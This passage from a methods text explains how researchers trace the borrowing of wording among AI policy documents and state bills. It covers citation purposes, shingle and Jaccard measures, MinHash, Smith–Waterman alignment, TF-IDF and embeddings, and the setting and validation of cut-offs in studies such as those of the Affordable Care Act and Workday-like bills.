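### Why drafters cite

If only 8 of 61 citations record a borrowing, the others must be there for different reasons. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022) repeats a distinction between three uses of research. Instrumental use feeds directly into a policy. Conceptual use changes how people think over a longer period. Symbolic use means picking out a finding to support a political argument.

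Vilkins and Grant studied 4,649 references in 80 Australian government publications and concluded that the evidence officials cite differs from the evidence they say they use. According to interviews and surveys summarised by Bornmann and colleagues, policymakers like to get scientific information from the internet, from meetings and by emailing colleagues. Little of that information would appear in a reference list.

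The documents in this section contain several kinds of citation:

- **Evidence.** The International Report cites Stelling and colleagues to support a factual statement about company frameworks.
- **Authority.** School guidance cites federal privacy law because schools have to obey it. SB 53's mention of the California Report probably belongs here too, since the governor had asked for the report.
- **Courtesy.** A list of other states' guidance helps readers and acknowledges colleagues, but commits the citing state to nothing.
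- **Disagreement.** Stelling and colleagues cite twelve company frameworks and give them scores between 8% and 34%. Pistillo cites three of the same frameworks and reports complaints that their thresholds are too loosely defined.

The matrix records each of these citations as a 1, whatever its purpose. A widely criticised framework could therefore have a higher in-degree than one that several governments copied without citing. Researchers can reduce the problem by coding the purpose of each citation, as Memon and colleagues did.

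Citations can also be indirect. Bornmann and colleagues analysed 10,846 climate policy documents and propose a simple chain in which scientific assessments lead to policy briefs and plain-language summaries, then to government reports, and finally to legislation. If that is right, a law's drafters will rarely cite the original research even when it influenced them, because they encountered it in a government report.

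Frontier AI has a citation chain roughly like the one in the climate model. The California Report cites the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, and SB 53 names the California Report. One of those citations is for a definition of artificial general intelligence, so the chain does not by itself show that a list of risks passed from one document to the next. Unlike the climate chain, this one continues past the law, since the next assessment, the 2026 International Report, cites SB 53 as an example of mandatory transparency.

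### Why statutes rarely cite what they copy

SB 53 is unusual in naming a policy report, and it does so in its findings, the introductory part of a statute that explains why the legislature acted. A drafter who only wants to acknowledge a source has good reason to leave it out of the sections that impose duties. Courts try to give effect to the words of a statute, so a reference to another document in a definition would raise the question of whether the legislature meant to adopt that document as well.

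When a statute cites another law, it is usually because the reader needs that law to apply the statute. A drafter who likes an existing definition can cite it, perhaps without repeating any of its wording, or copy it out, which makes a citation unnecessary. Executive Order 14110 did both for the term "artificial intelligence", citing the definition in an existing federal statute and then writing it out. Because citation and copying are often alternatives in legislation, a citation network will tend to miss the cases where drafters copied most fully.

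Legislators, unlike academics, also customarily reuse one another's wording without citing it. Doing so helps to harmonise rules across states, which the California Report encourages so that developers have less to comply with. A bill's sponsor may also prefer not to reveal that the wording came from another state, a company or a campaign group.

A law's sources are more likely to be acknowledged in committee analyses, hearing records and the sponsor's statements than in the law itself. Adding these documents to the corpus and linking each one to its bill can supply some of the citations missing from a statute's row. Without them, a model bill that ten legislatures had copied word for word could still have an in-degree of zero.

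## Detecting copied and adapted wording

When legislatures copy a model bill without citing it, software can still find the copied wording. Detection methods differ mainly in how much rewording they allow. Some find only identical runs of words. Others compare meaning, so they can catch paraphrases, but they also match passages whose drafters had the same idea independently.

The American order refers to "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use". The Chinese framework, from TC260, refers to "reducing the capability requirements for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use". These phrases make a good test because a reader sees the resemblance at once, although the wording differs.

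### Shingles, Jaccard similarity and containment

A *shingle* is a run of k consecutive words. Software puts two texts into lower case, strips the punctuation and lists every shingle in each, so a text of n words yields n − k + 1 of them. The usual score is the same Jaccard similarity that compares reference lists. If $S(A)$ is the set of shingles in text A, then

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S(A) \cap S(B)|}{|S(A) \cup S(B)|}$$

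Counting "non-experts" as one word, the American phrase has nine five-word shingles and the Chinese phrase has eight. They share two, both from "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire". The two phrases contain 15 different shingles in total, so their similarity is 2/15, or 0.13. With ten-word shingles, the similarity is zero.

Even a trivial edit lowers the score noticeably. Changing "50" to "fifty" well inside a 40-word passage with no repeated shingles changes every shingle that contains that word.

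| | Five-word shingles | Ten-word shingles |
|---|---|---|
| Shingles in each version | 36 | 31 |
| Shared by both versions | 31 | 21 |
| Found in at least one version | 41 | 41 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Similarity after writing all numbers as figures | 1 | 1 |

Writing all numbers in the same form restores the match completely. A drafter who replaces "people" with "individuals" will lower the score in the same way, but synonyms have no equally simple fix.

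Short shingles survive editing better, but they match by chance more often. Memon and colleagues reported results for five-, eight- and ten-word shingles, so their comparison of school guidance does not depend on one length.

Jaccard similarity has a different problem with risk lists, which are short passages in long documents. SB 53's list of about 130 words has 126 five-word shingles. Suppose another state pasted it unchanged into a 5,000-word law, which has 4,996. The Jaccard similarity of the list and the law would be 126/4,996, or 0.025, lower than the score for the American and Chinese phrases. *Containment* avoids this by dividing by the size of the list alone:

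$$C(A,B) = \frac{|S(A) \cap S(B)|}{|S(A)|}$$

Here A is the list and B is the law. The containment of the list in the law is 1, but because the measure is asymmetric, the containment of the law in the list is still only 0.025. This difference reflects the lengths of the two texts and doesn't show who copied whom.

Containment can be misleading when the list is very short. The phrase "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" is one five-word shingle, and it appears in many unrelated texts. In a list with ten shingles, that stock phrase alone would produce a containment of 0.1.

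### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

Fifty instruments make 1,225 pairs, and a laptop can compare them all directly. Legislatures produce far more text. For *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) collected every version of every bill from the US Congress of 2009–10. The bills' sections made 7.2 billion pairs.

*MinHash* shrinks each document before the comparison. A hash function turns every shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle. The software keeps only the smallest number from each document. Every shingle in either document is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two documents' minimums match only if the shingle that has it is in both. The probability of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each document a *signature*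 of 100 numbers. The signatures for the two versions of the 40-word passage would match in about 76 places, give or take 4.

Comparing billions of signatures would still take a long time. *Locality-sensitive hashing* sorts them so that similar documents tend to land together. It might cut each signature into 20 bands of five numbers and compare two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. The chance of that is

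$$P = 1 - (1 - J^5)^{20}$$

For the 40-word passage, P is above 99% with five-word shingles and 51% with ten-word shingles. For SB 53's list and the 5,000-word law that contains it, P is about one in five million, so the method would almost certainly miss the copied list. Researchers can avoid this by cutting the law into overlapping windows of about the list's length and hashing each window separately.

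Wilkerson and colleagues instead indexed ten-word shingles that occurred more than once, dropped very common ones as probable boilerplate, and kept pairs of sections that shared at least five. This left about 1.6 million pairs. They had estimated that a standard plagiarism program would need more than 2,000 hours of computing to process the full set, and the filter cut this to a couple of hours.

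The filter works well for bills that reuse whole provisions but could discard adapted risk lists. Five consecutive ten-word shingles require an unbroken run of 14 words. The 40-word passage would pass because its two versions share 21 ten-word shingles. The American and Chinese phrases share no run longer than six words, so the software would drop the pair unless the texts matched elsewhere.

A pair that passes the filter is only a possible case of reuse. *FindMyText* (2026), which describes a system for finding text fragments in very large web collections, recommends treating the system's output the same way.

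### Smith–Waterman local alignment

T. F. Smith and M. S. Waterman devised this method in 1981 to compare genetic sequences. It finds the stretches of two texts that match best, allowing for changed, added and missing words. Suppose two identical words earn 2 points, two different words lose 1, and skipping a word in either text loses 2. The software fills a table with a row for each word of one text and a column for each word of the other. Each cell holds the score of the best alignment that ends at those two words:

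$$H_{i,j} = \max \begin{cases} 0 \\ H_{i-1,j-1} + s(x_i, y_j) \\ H_{i-1,j} - 2 \\ H_{i,j-1} - 2 \end{cases}$$

Here $s(x_i, y_j)$ is 2 if the words are the same and −1 if they differ. The zero lets an alignment start afresh anywhere, so unrelated text before the match does no harm. This is the table for the ends of the two phrases, with the Chinese version down the side and the American version across the top:

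| | design | synthesize | acquire | or | use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **design** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **synthesize** | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **acquire** | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **and** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **use** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

In the cell where "and" meets "or", pairing the two words subtracts 1 point from the 6 diagonally above, leaving 5. Skipping either word would subtract 2 points from a neighbouring 4, leaving only 2, so the cell gets 5. To recover the alignment, the software starts at the highest score, 7, and works back through 5, 6, 4 and 2, which gives four matches and one mismatch. On the full phrases, the best alignment starts at "for" and scores 13.

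Changing "50" to "fifty" in the 40-word passage affects only one position. The other 39 still match, so the score is 77 out of a possible 80.

Wilkerson and colleagues aligned characters rather than words. A match added 2 points and a mismatch subtracted 1. Starting a gap subtracted 5 points, and each character in it subtracted another 0.5, so one long insertion lowers the score less than several short ones of the same total length. One of their examples is a rule on breaks for nursing mothers. A Senate bill from June 2009 said that employers need not pay an employee for the time, and the Affordable Care Act repeated the sentence but inserted "receiving reasonable break time under paragraph 1" after "employee". The insertion is 50 characters long, including the extra space, so it subtracts 30 points, which 15 matching characters would offset.

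The Senate bill never left committee, so a study of enacted laws would have missed it. The matching text covers only 59% of the section in the bill and 55% of the section in the law. A *global* alignment scores two texts from end to end, so the unmatched text would have lowered the score. Local alignment scores only the matching passages, so it is also suitable for finding a risk list inside a long statute.

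Because scores grow with length, a long stretch of routine wording can score higher than a short list that someone copied exactly. Dividing each score by the highest score possible for the shorter text makes comparisons fairer. The 40-word passage then scores 0.96, and TC260's phrase scores 13/24, or 0.54.

Reordering is harder to handle, because an alignment can only move forwards through both texts. If one list has "chemical, biological" and the other "biological, chemical", the alignment can match only one of the two words. The method is also slow on long texts, because aligning two 5,000-word laws requires a table of 25 million cells.

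### Edit distance and partial ratios

Edit distance is the number of changes that turn one piece of text into another. It suits comparisons of sentences, which are short enough for the software to compare in full. If $d$ counts the characters to delete or insert, and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths of the two texts, a common similarity score is

$$r = 1 - \frac{d}{|x| + |y|}$$

The phrases "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" and "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" have 35 and 36 characters. Changing "or" to "and" takes two deletions and three insertions, so the phrases' similarity score is 1 − 5/71, or 93%.

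Differences in length lower this score sharply. SB 53 words one condition in two ways, "if the conduct had been committed by a human" and "if committed by a human", and the two score only 69%. A *partial ratio* compares the shorter text with the best-matching part of the longer one, which raises this pair's score above 90%.

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, an American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University study of 1,804 bills. They split the bills into sentences, kept those of at least ten words and compared them with three model bills. They also compared one model, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, with the proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. When they plotted every sentence in one against every sentence in the other, the matches formed a nearly straight diagonal line, which means the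 matching sentences came in almost the same order. The line broke where the federal bill left out the model's title on data security.

Partial ratios are poor at detecting small edits that change legal meaning. Changing "shall" to "shall not" adds only four characters, counting the space, and hardly lowers the score of a long sentence. Changing a computing threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 replaces a single digit. Someone still has to read the matches to check whether the duty is the same.

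Sentence boundaries can also complicate matching, because one law may list all its risks in a single sentence with lettered clauses while another gives each risk its own sentence. A partial ratio can match the short sentences to parts of the long one, but a short clause may fall below the ten-word minimum and drop out.

### TF-IDF weighting

The methods so far give a shared "synthesize" no more credit than any other word of the same length. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. The weight of term $t$ in document $d$ is

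$$w_{t,d} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,d} \times \log \frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}$ is the number of times the term appears in the document, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $\mathrm{df}_t$ is the number that contain the term. Suppose 90 documents out of 100 contain "model" and four contain "synthesize". One use of "model" has a weight of 0.11, and one use of "synthesize" has a weight of 3.22.

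Each document becomes a list of weights, or *vector*, and the software compares two vectors by their *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

The similarity score is 1 when two documents use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Word order does not affect the score, so a reordered list still matches, but two documents can also score high by using the same unusual words in unrelated sentences. Counting pairs of adjacent words as terms captures a little of the word order.

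TF-IDF scores also depend on which documents are in the collection. "Radiological" is rare in legislation generally, but it may appear in most of the frontier AI instruments being compared, in which case it would get little weight. Calculating the weights from a broader set of laws would avoid this.

BM25, a related formula that search engines use, also adjusts for repetition and document length. Mori, Yih and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval*, give the score of document $d$ for a query $q$ as

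$$\sum_{t \in q \cap d} \log\!\left(\frac{N - \mathrm{df}_t + 0.5}{\mathrm{df}_t + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}\,(k_1 + 1)}{\mathrm{tf}_{t,d} + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

where $l_d$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length. With the usual settings, $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$, ten uses of a word in a document of average length count only about twice as much as one. In this version of the formula, a word that appears in more than half the documents gets a negative weight. Sharing "radiological" could then lower the score of two risk lists.

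### Embeddings and paraphrase

The methods above all need some shared words, so they would probably miss the match between the loss-of-control passages in the American order and those in SB 53.

A *sentence embedding* instead represents a sentence's meaning as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A language model produces the vectors, giving similar ones to sentences with similar meanings. Software then compares them by cosine similarity, as with TF-IDF. Memon and colleagues treated a cosine of at least 0.80 as a close paraphrase, 0.90 as a near-duplicate and 0.98 as verbatim copying, but suitable cut-offs depend on the model and the texts.

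Researchers can use such scores to detect whether a sentence reuses earlier text and to identify the source. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) treats these tasks separately in work on ancient-language texts that reuse the Bible. It detects reuse by a sentence's highest similarity to any verse, and identifies the source by ranking the verses by similarity. A clause in a risk list may score high against several earlier policy documents, so software could detect likely reuse and still rank the wrong source first.

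Methods that count shared words can still compete with embeddings on formulaic legal language. Judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union often repeat earlier judgments word for word or nearly so, and they cite the exact paragraph. Mori and colleagues tested how well different methods could find the paragraphs cited by a given paragraph among tens of thousands of earlier ones. On average, BM25, a word-matching method, placed 63.6% of the cited paragraphs in its top five results. The best of five embedding models without special training, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, placed 61.3%. That model also beat a newer OpenAI model, so newer models are not necessarily better for this task.

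Embedding models did better after training on the court's own citations. One that had already learned from English-language legal texts then beat BM25 on every measure, and a smaller model beat it on all but one measure. Both needed tens of thousands of known citations, far more than the few dozen frontier AI instruments could supply.

BM25's advantage over embeddings was in longer paragraphs with fewer verbatim quotations, the opposite of what one might expect. Mori and colleagues suggest that the text around a quotation adds noise to the embedding. If so, researchers looking for a risk list should embed individual clauses rather than whole sections.

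State legislatures that copy one another's bills probably resemble the court, so methods based on shared words should work well on their bills. A company that rewrites a government's risk list in its own style leaves fewer shared words for these methods to detect.

Embeddings also match independent statements of the same idea. Two drafters who worry about AI systems escaping human control may write sentences with very similar meanings without having read each other's work. A high cosine similarity is therefore weaker evidence that one text drew on another than a long run of identical words, although comparing embeddings finds more of the real adaptations.

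The same property makes embeddings useful for counting risk categories. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compares AI policy documents with written descriptions of 31 policy attributes rather than with one another. A researcher could write a description of loss of control and score each policy document against it to help show how far the category had spread, whatever its source.

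Cosine scores can also change with how a model was trained. *GLARE* (2024), which describes a system for matching court appeals to legal themes, cites a warning by Steck and colleagues that the cosine similarity of learned embeddings can be arbitrary. The system's designers therefore also tested BM25. For risk lists, a researcher could run two unrelated embedding models and be wary of any match that only one finds.

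### Asking a language model

A language model can also compare two passages and assess whether one is adapted from the other. Unlike a single similarity score, it can point out the changes. However, it may misquote a passage or report one that does not exist.

*OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for checking the originality of research papers, addresses this by combining the two approaches. A language model looks for overlapping passages of 30 words or more in two papers and labels each overlap as direct copying or paraphrase. Separate software then checks that the passages appear in the full texts of both papers. This catches quotations the model invented, but not cases where it labels independently written passages as copied or paraphrased.

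The procedure would need some changes for policy texts. TC260's phrase is only 12 words long, so the 30-word minimum is too high for some adapted lists. A model's training data may also include news reports that one state copied another, which could bias its comparison of the texts. Removing names and dates from the texts before giving them to the model would reduce that risk.

### Matching across languages

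Shingles, alignment and TF-IDF work across languages only after translation, and the translator's choices then affect the score. Pham and colleagues left out Puerto Rico's bills, more than 20 of which concern AI, because their software could not handle Spanish. Multilingual embeddings avoid translation by representing sentences in different languages as comparable vectors.

Methods for matching legal provisions are much less accurate across legal systems than within one. *Bridging National and International Legal Data* (Nakamura, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.768 for Japan's electricity and gas laws, which have many parallel provisions, but only 0.348 for the family law sections of the Japanese and German civil codes. An F1 score combines the share of reported matches that are right with the share of real matches found, and a perfect score is 1. In both tests a match meant that two provisions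 corresponded, not that one came from the other, so tracing copying would be harder still.

Nakamura has also built a prototype for the Japanese, Korean and French civil codes. An embedding model shortlists foreign provisions for each Japanese one, and a slower model then rescores each pair by processing both texts together. The network diagram includes Korean matches that score at least 0.95 and French ones that score at least 0.80. Nakamura chose separate cut-offs to keep the number of links comparable, so the network cannot show which country's law is closer to Japan's. The same caution applies to a study comparing an American risk list with Chinese and French ones.

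Baba Ahmadi, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, further trained three multilingual models on 24,953 documents of EU environmental legislation in 25 languages. The models became better at finding the right text, even in languages absent from the extra training. This is encouraging for work on the EU AI Act. Detecting that a Chinese framework has adapted part of an American sentence is harder, because EU language versions are meant to match one another closely and these texts are not.

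Adapted text may not match its source sentence for sentence. *Rewrite the News* (2026), a study of reuse between news agencies in different languages, describes editors who select, summarise and merge foreign material, so that several sentences in one story can correspond to several in another. A drafter who condenses a page on AI risks into one clause does much the same. Comparing short groups of sentences as well as single ones can find some of these cases.

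### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does this long law contain this short list, almost word for word? | Shingles with containment | Small edits break the match, and stock phrases create false ones |
| Which documents in a huge collection are nearly identical? | MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing | Misses a short passage inside a long document |
| Which stretch of text do two documents share, and what changed? | Smith–Waterman alignment | Slow on long texts and poor with reordered lists |
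| Which sentences of a model bill reappear in another bill? | Partial ratio | A small edit that reverses the meaning hardly lowers the score |
| Which documents share unusual vocabulary? | TF-IDF or BM25 | Ignores word order, and the weights depend on the collection |
| Which passages express the same idea in different words or languages? | Sentence embeddings | Also matches independent statements of the idea |
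| How does one passage rework another? | Language-model judgment, with quotations checked by alignment | Real quotations can still support a wrong conclusion |

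## Telling copying from coincidence: thresholds, tests and findings

All these methods produce scores, but a researcher still has to decide which scores indicate copying. TC260's phrase about non-experts scored 54% of the maximum possible when aligned with the American order. Whether that is high depends on how often unrelated policy texts score at least as high.

Researchers usually turn similarity scores into findings by removing boilerplate, choosing a cut-off, and reading a sample of the matches to see how many were actually copied.

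### Removing boilerplate

Bills on unrelated subjects share a lot of standard wording, such as "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly". Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp ran into this when they compared the Affordable Care Act, the US health care law of 2010, with other bills from the same Congress. They sorted 3,400 matching passages by hand into six categories. Boilerplate was the largest category, and only about 16% of the passages contained a policy idea that both texts shared.

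The simplest way to exclude boilerplate is to drop sections by their headings. In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) split 10,621 bills from the same Congress into 175,736 subsections and removed 26,055 whose headings usually introduce boilerplate. This method is quick and easy to repeat, but it misses boilerplate under other headings and removes any original provisions under the listed ones.

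Wilkerson and colleagues instead trained software on their labelled passages to recognise boilerplate. It caught 91% of the boilerplate, but nearly a quarter of the passages it flagged were not boilerplate.

A gentler option is to lower the scores of common wording without deleting anything. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, compared each match with 1,000 others chosen at random from their collection of state bills. If $S$ is the original alignment score, $m$ is the matching text and $m_i$ is the text of the $i$-th random match, the adjusted score is

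$$S^* = S\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \cos(m, m_i)\right)$$

Suppose two matches both score 200. If the first has an average cosine similarity of 0.7 with the random matches and the second has an average of 0.2, their scores fall to 60 and 160, respectively.

This method needs no hand labelling. But like TF-IDF, it would lower the score of a risk list that many frontier AI drafters had copied, unless the random matches came from a broader set of laws.

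### Choosing a cut-off and checking it

Researchers measure a cut-off's errors with *precision*, the share of reported matches that are real, and *recall*, the share of real matches that the method reports. Raising the cut-off usually improves precision and lowers recall.

*STEREO* (2021), a collection of reused text from scientific papers, favours precision. On a standard set of 10,000 document pairs, its software had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.46, so few of its matches were wrong but it missed more than half of the reuse. Recall fell to 0.1 for summarised text, so similar software would probably miss most condensed risk lists.

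A high similarity cut-off can still admit many false matches. Kim and colleagues had annotators read a sample of subsection pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Excluding boilerplate, 2,417 of the 4,721 pairs (51%) shared no policy idea. The annotators' average kappa was 0.81, so careless reading is unlikely to explain the result. The 51% figure can't be applied to other texts, but it is a good reason to check any similarity cut-off by hand, including the 0.80 that Memon and colleagues used for close paraphrases.

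Wilkerson and colleagues used their labelled passages to choose a cut-off of 1,046 points. Each matching character scores two points, so a passage needs at least 523 matching characters, or very roughly 85 words. A copy of SB 53's whole list, at about 130 words, would probably pass. TC260's phrase has only 92 characters, so even a perfect copy could score at most 184 points.

At that cut-off, after the software had removed text it classified as boilerplate, precision was 65% and recall was 97.3%. The recall figure overstates performance because the labelled passages had already passed the filter requiring several shared ten-word shingles, so any copied text the filter had discarded could not count as a miss.

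Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the software had failed to recognise. The researchers therefore labelled another 2,000 passages and improved the filter before producing their main results, so the 65% figure applies to the earlier version.

The size of the hand-checked sample also matters. If someone reads 100 matches and judges 65 to be real, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real matches runs from about 56% to 74%. That person also needs a written rule for what counts as a real match. Kim and colleagues point out that changing "tax credit" to "tax exemption" can make a different policy, even though nearly all the words are the same.

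Language models can help find errors, but someone has to check their suggestions. Memon and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to review 1,080 coding decisions that two people had made. The model flagged 145, and after reading each case, the researchers agreed with 60 of the flags (41%).

### Why rare copying produces many false matches

When real copying is rare among the pairs compared, as it nearly always is, a method with a very low error rate can still be wrong about most of the matches it reports.

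The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University collected 1,804 AI bills, which form 1,626,306 pairs. Suppose that 500 of these pairs involve copying, and that software finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other pairs. These rates are invented, but they would be good for real software.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 450 | 50 | 500 |
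| Not copied | 1,626 | 1,624,180 | 1,625,806 |
| Total | 2,076 | 1,624,230 | 1,626,306 |

Only 450 of the 2,076 flagged pairs are real, so precision is about 22%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of pairs that involve copying, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is about 0.03%. If the same software were tested on a sample in which half the pairs were copied, its precision would be 99.9%. A precision figure therefore applies only to collections where copying is about as common as it was in the test.

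Recall is hard to check in such a large collection. The 50 missed pairs are among 1.6 million that the software rejected, so a random sample of 1,000 rejected pairs would probably contain none of them. Researchers can sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where misses are more likely, or test the software on ground truth, meaning cases whose history they know from other evidence.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 73%. Researchers can also reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing each bill with three suspected sources, rather than with every other bill, leaves only 5,412 comparisons. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, these would produce about five false matches.

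Fifty frontier AI instruments form only 1,225 pairs, so a false-match rate of 0.1% would give about one false match. If the researcher instead compares clauses, and each document has 100, there are 12.25 million pairs of clauses from different documents, and the same rate would give 12,250 false matches. Comparing only the clauses that define or list risks keeps the number manageable.

### The Affordable Care Act and 500,000 state bills

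Two studies of American legislation established text reuse as a way of tracing policy. Wilkerson and colleagues wanted to know where the contents of the Affordable Care Act came from. The act's official history contains little about where its provisions originated, because the Senate took a short House bill on mortgage subsidies for service members and replaced the text with its health care plan.

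They kept matches that scored above 1,046, contained "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", and did not look like boilerplate. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 bills introduced earlier in the same Congress. Only four of those bills became law on their own. Republicans sponsored about a quarter of the matching House bills and 22% of the matching Senate bills, though every Republican in Congress opposed the final law.

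The bill had nothing to do with health care until late 2009, so earlier health bills could not have copied from it, which strengthens the case that it borrowed from them. Some provisions also have outside evidence of borrowing. According to Representative Carolyn Maloney's website, the law's rule on breaks for nursing mothers came from a bill that she and Senator Jeff Merkley had sponsored. Wilkerson and colleagues still state that text reuse cannot establish causality and that their claims of influence rest partly on context.

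Their cut-off may not suit other subjects. Congress receives hundreds of bills that suspend a tariff on a single product, and two of them may differ only in the few characters that give a fibre's thickness. A method that tolerates small differences would treat these as the same policy. For this reason, the researchers left out tariffs and several other subjects when they extended the work to the whole Congress.

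Linder and colleagues studied a larger set of about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. A search engine picked the 500 most similar bills for each one, and alignment software scored the pairs. Of some 225 million pairs, about 1.3 million scored above 100. The scores are not comparable with Wilkerson's because the software aligned words instead of characters.

They ran three tests against outside evidence:

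- **Subject tables.** The National Conference of State Legislatures publishes tables of bills on particular subjects. The researchers took 1,000 bills from 34 tables and asked whether a high score predicted that two bills shared a table, as 6% of pairs did. Precision was very high for scores above 100, but recall was low.
- **Earlier patterns of adoption.** Previous research had used the order in which states adopted policies to infer which states tended to follow which. Where such a tie existed, the expected total of alignment scores between the two states was 46% higher.
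- **Sponsors' politics.** High scores were more common when the two sponsors had similar ideologies. For typical pairs, which had very low scores, ideology made little difference.

In the first test, the researchers also averaged precision over all levels of recall. Alignment scored 0.17, compared with 0.15 for a simple comparison of vocabulary and 0.06 for guessing. Its advantage over the vocabulary comparison is small, but the test was harsh. Two bills can belong in the same table because they cover the same subject, even if their drafters never saw each other's work, and alignment would rightly give such a pair a low score.

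The three tests support the claim in the paper's subtitle, that text reuse measures policy similarity. They do not give an error rate for detecting copying, because none of them used pairs known to be copied.

The study also shows that a finding can depend on the cut-off. Linder and colleagues asked whether Republican legislators' bills were more alike across states than Democrats' bills.

| Alignment score | Republican pairs above it | Democratic pairs above it |
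|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.656% | 0.433% |
| 1,000 | 0.0119% | 0.0130% |
| 5,000 | 0.0013% | 0.0006% |

Republican bills were more alike at cut-offs of 100 and 5,000, but at 1,000 there was no clear difference between the parties. Reporting only the result at 1,000 would have led to a different conclusion, so it is safer to publish results at several cut-offs.

### AI bills and three model bills

The ACLU and Brown study applied similar methods to AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Pham and colleagues looked for three model bills. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and another from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model laws for state legislators. Workday, a large human resources software company, reportedly wrote the third.

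They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a partial match of 80% or more in the bill. They chose ten after looking at how many sentences typically matched, partly so that one rule would work for all three models. Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee model, nine to Workday's and four to ALEC's. Together, these bills make up at most 1.4% of the collection.

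Pham and colleagues could check their results against a journalist's earlier list of bills that resembled Workday's model. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, published in March 2024, named bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. The researchers largely reproduced this list, but they missed Connecticut's SB 2, which fell below their cut-off, and added Oklahoma's HB 3835.

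The Connecticut bill is an awkward omission because the evidence of contact is unusually good. Its sponsor, Senator James Maroney, told The Record that Workday had sent him the model bill and that he had considered its ideas. Key language in his bill matched the model bill almost word for word. But Maroney also said his bill was still being refined, and Pham and colleagues compared only the latest version of each bill, so later amendments may have removed the matching sentences. The researchers also trimmed 245 long bills to the passages around AI keywords, keeping 23% of the text on average, which could have hidden matches too.

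In Oklahoma, by contrast, software found a bill, HB 3835, in a state missing from The Record's list. Whether that counts as a discovery depends on which list is the reference. The Communications Workers of America union (CWA, 2026) says that legislators had introduced "Workday bills" in at least 11 states, and credits the count to an October 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology. The union's list includes Oklahoma and all six of The Record's states, plus Colorado, Georgia, Vermont and Virginia.

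Pham and colleagues found Workday-like bills in six states. Counting by state, their results compare with the two lists as follows:

| List taken as the truth | States on the list | Found by Pham and colleagues | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Record | 6 | 5 | 83% | 83% |
| CWA | 11 | 6 | 55% | 100% |

The same results cover most of one list but miss many of the bills on the other. The lists' compilers may have defined a Workday bill differently. A bill can follow Workday's approach without sharing ten sentences with its model bill.

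Published summaries do not always mention the cases a test missed. In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, a short article about the study, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) describe the Oklahoma bill as an addition to the journalist's six but do not mention that Connecticut's bill failed their test.

A match with a model bill also doesn't show how the two came to share wording. Three of the nine Workday-like bills date from 2023, before The Record made the model public. Pham and colleagues say that Workday may have shared its text privately, or that some of these bills may have influenced the model. Workday told The Record that it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, so legislators there could have taken the wording from another state.

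### Rare copying across states, and the place of definitions

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a paper given at a conference in April 2026, seems at first to contradict all this. It covers more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and concludes that copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions, while repetition within a state is common. The conference website carries only a two-sentence overview of the paper, with no cut-off, error rates or count of matches, so it is unclear what the paper means by "rare".

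The paper probably comes from Eunji Emily Kim's doctoral research, as Kim's dissertation uses a collection of the same size and period. Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025) describes legislators who reintroduce their own bills in later sessions and others who file duplicates within a session. Bills in different states often use similar rhetoric, but text reuse across states and sessions is limited. Kim attributes much of the similarity to legislative routine and political signalling.

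Both sets of findings can be right. Pham and colleagues looked for bills that resembled three particular models and found some, whereas the conference paper describes the overall amount of copying among state AI bills.

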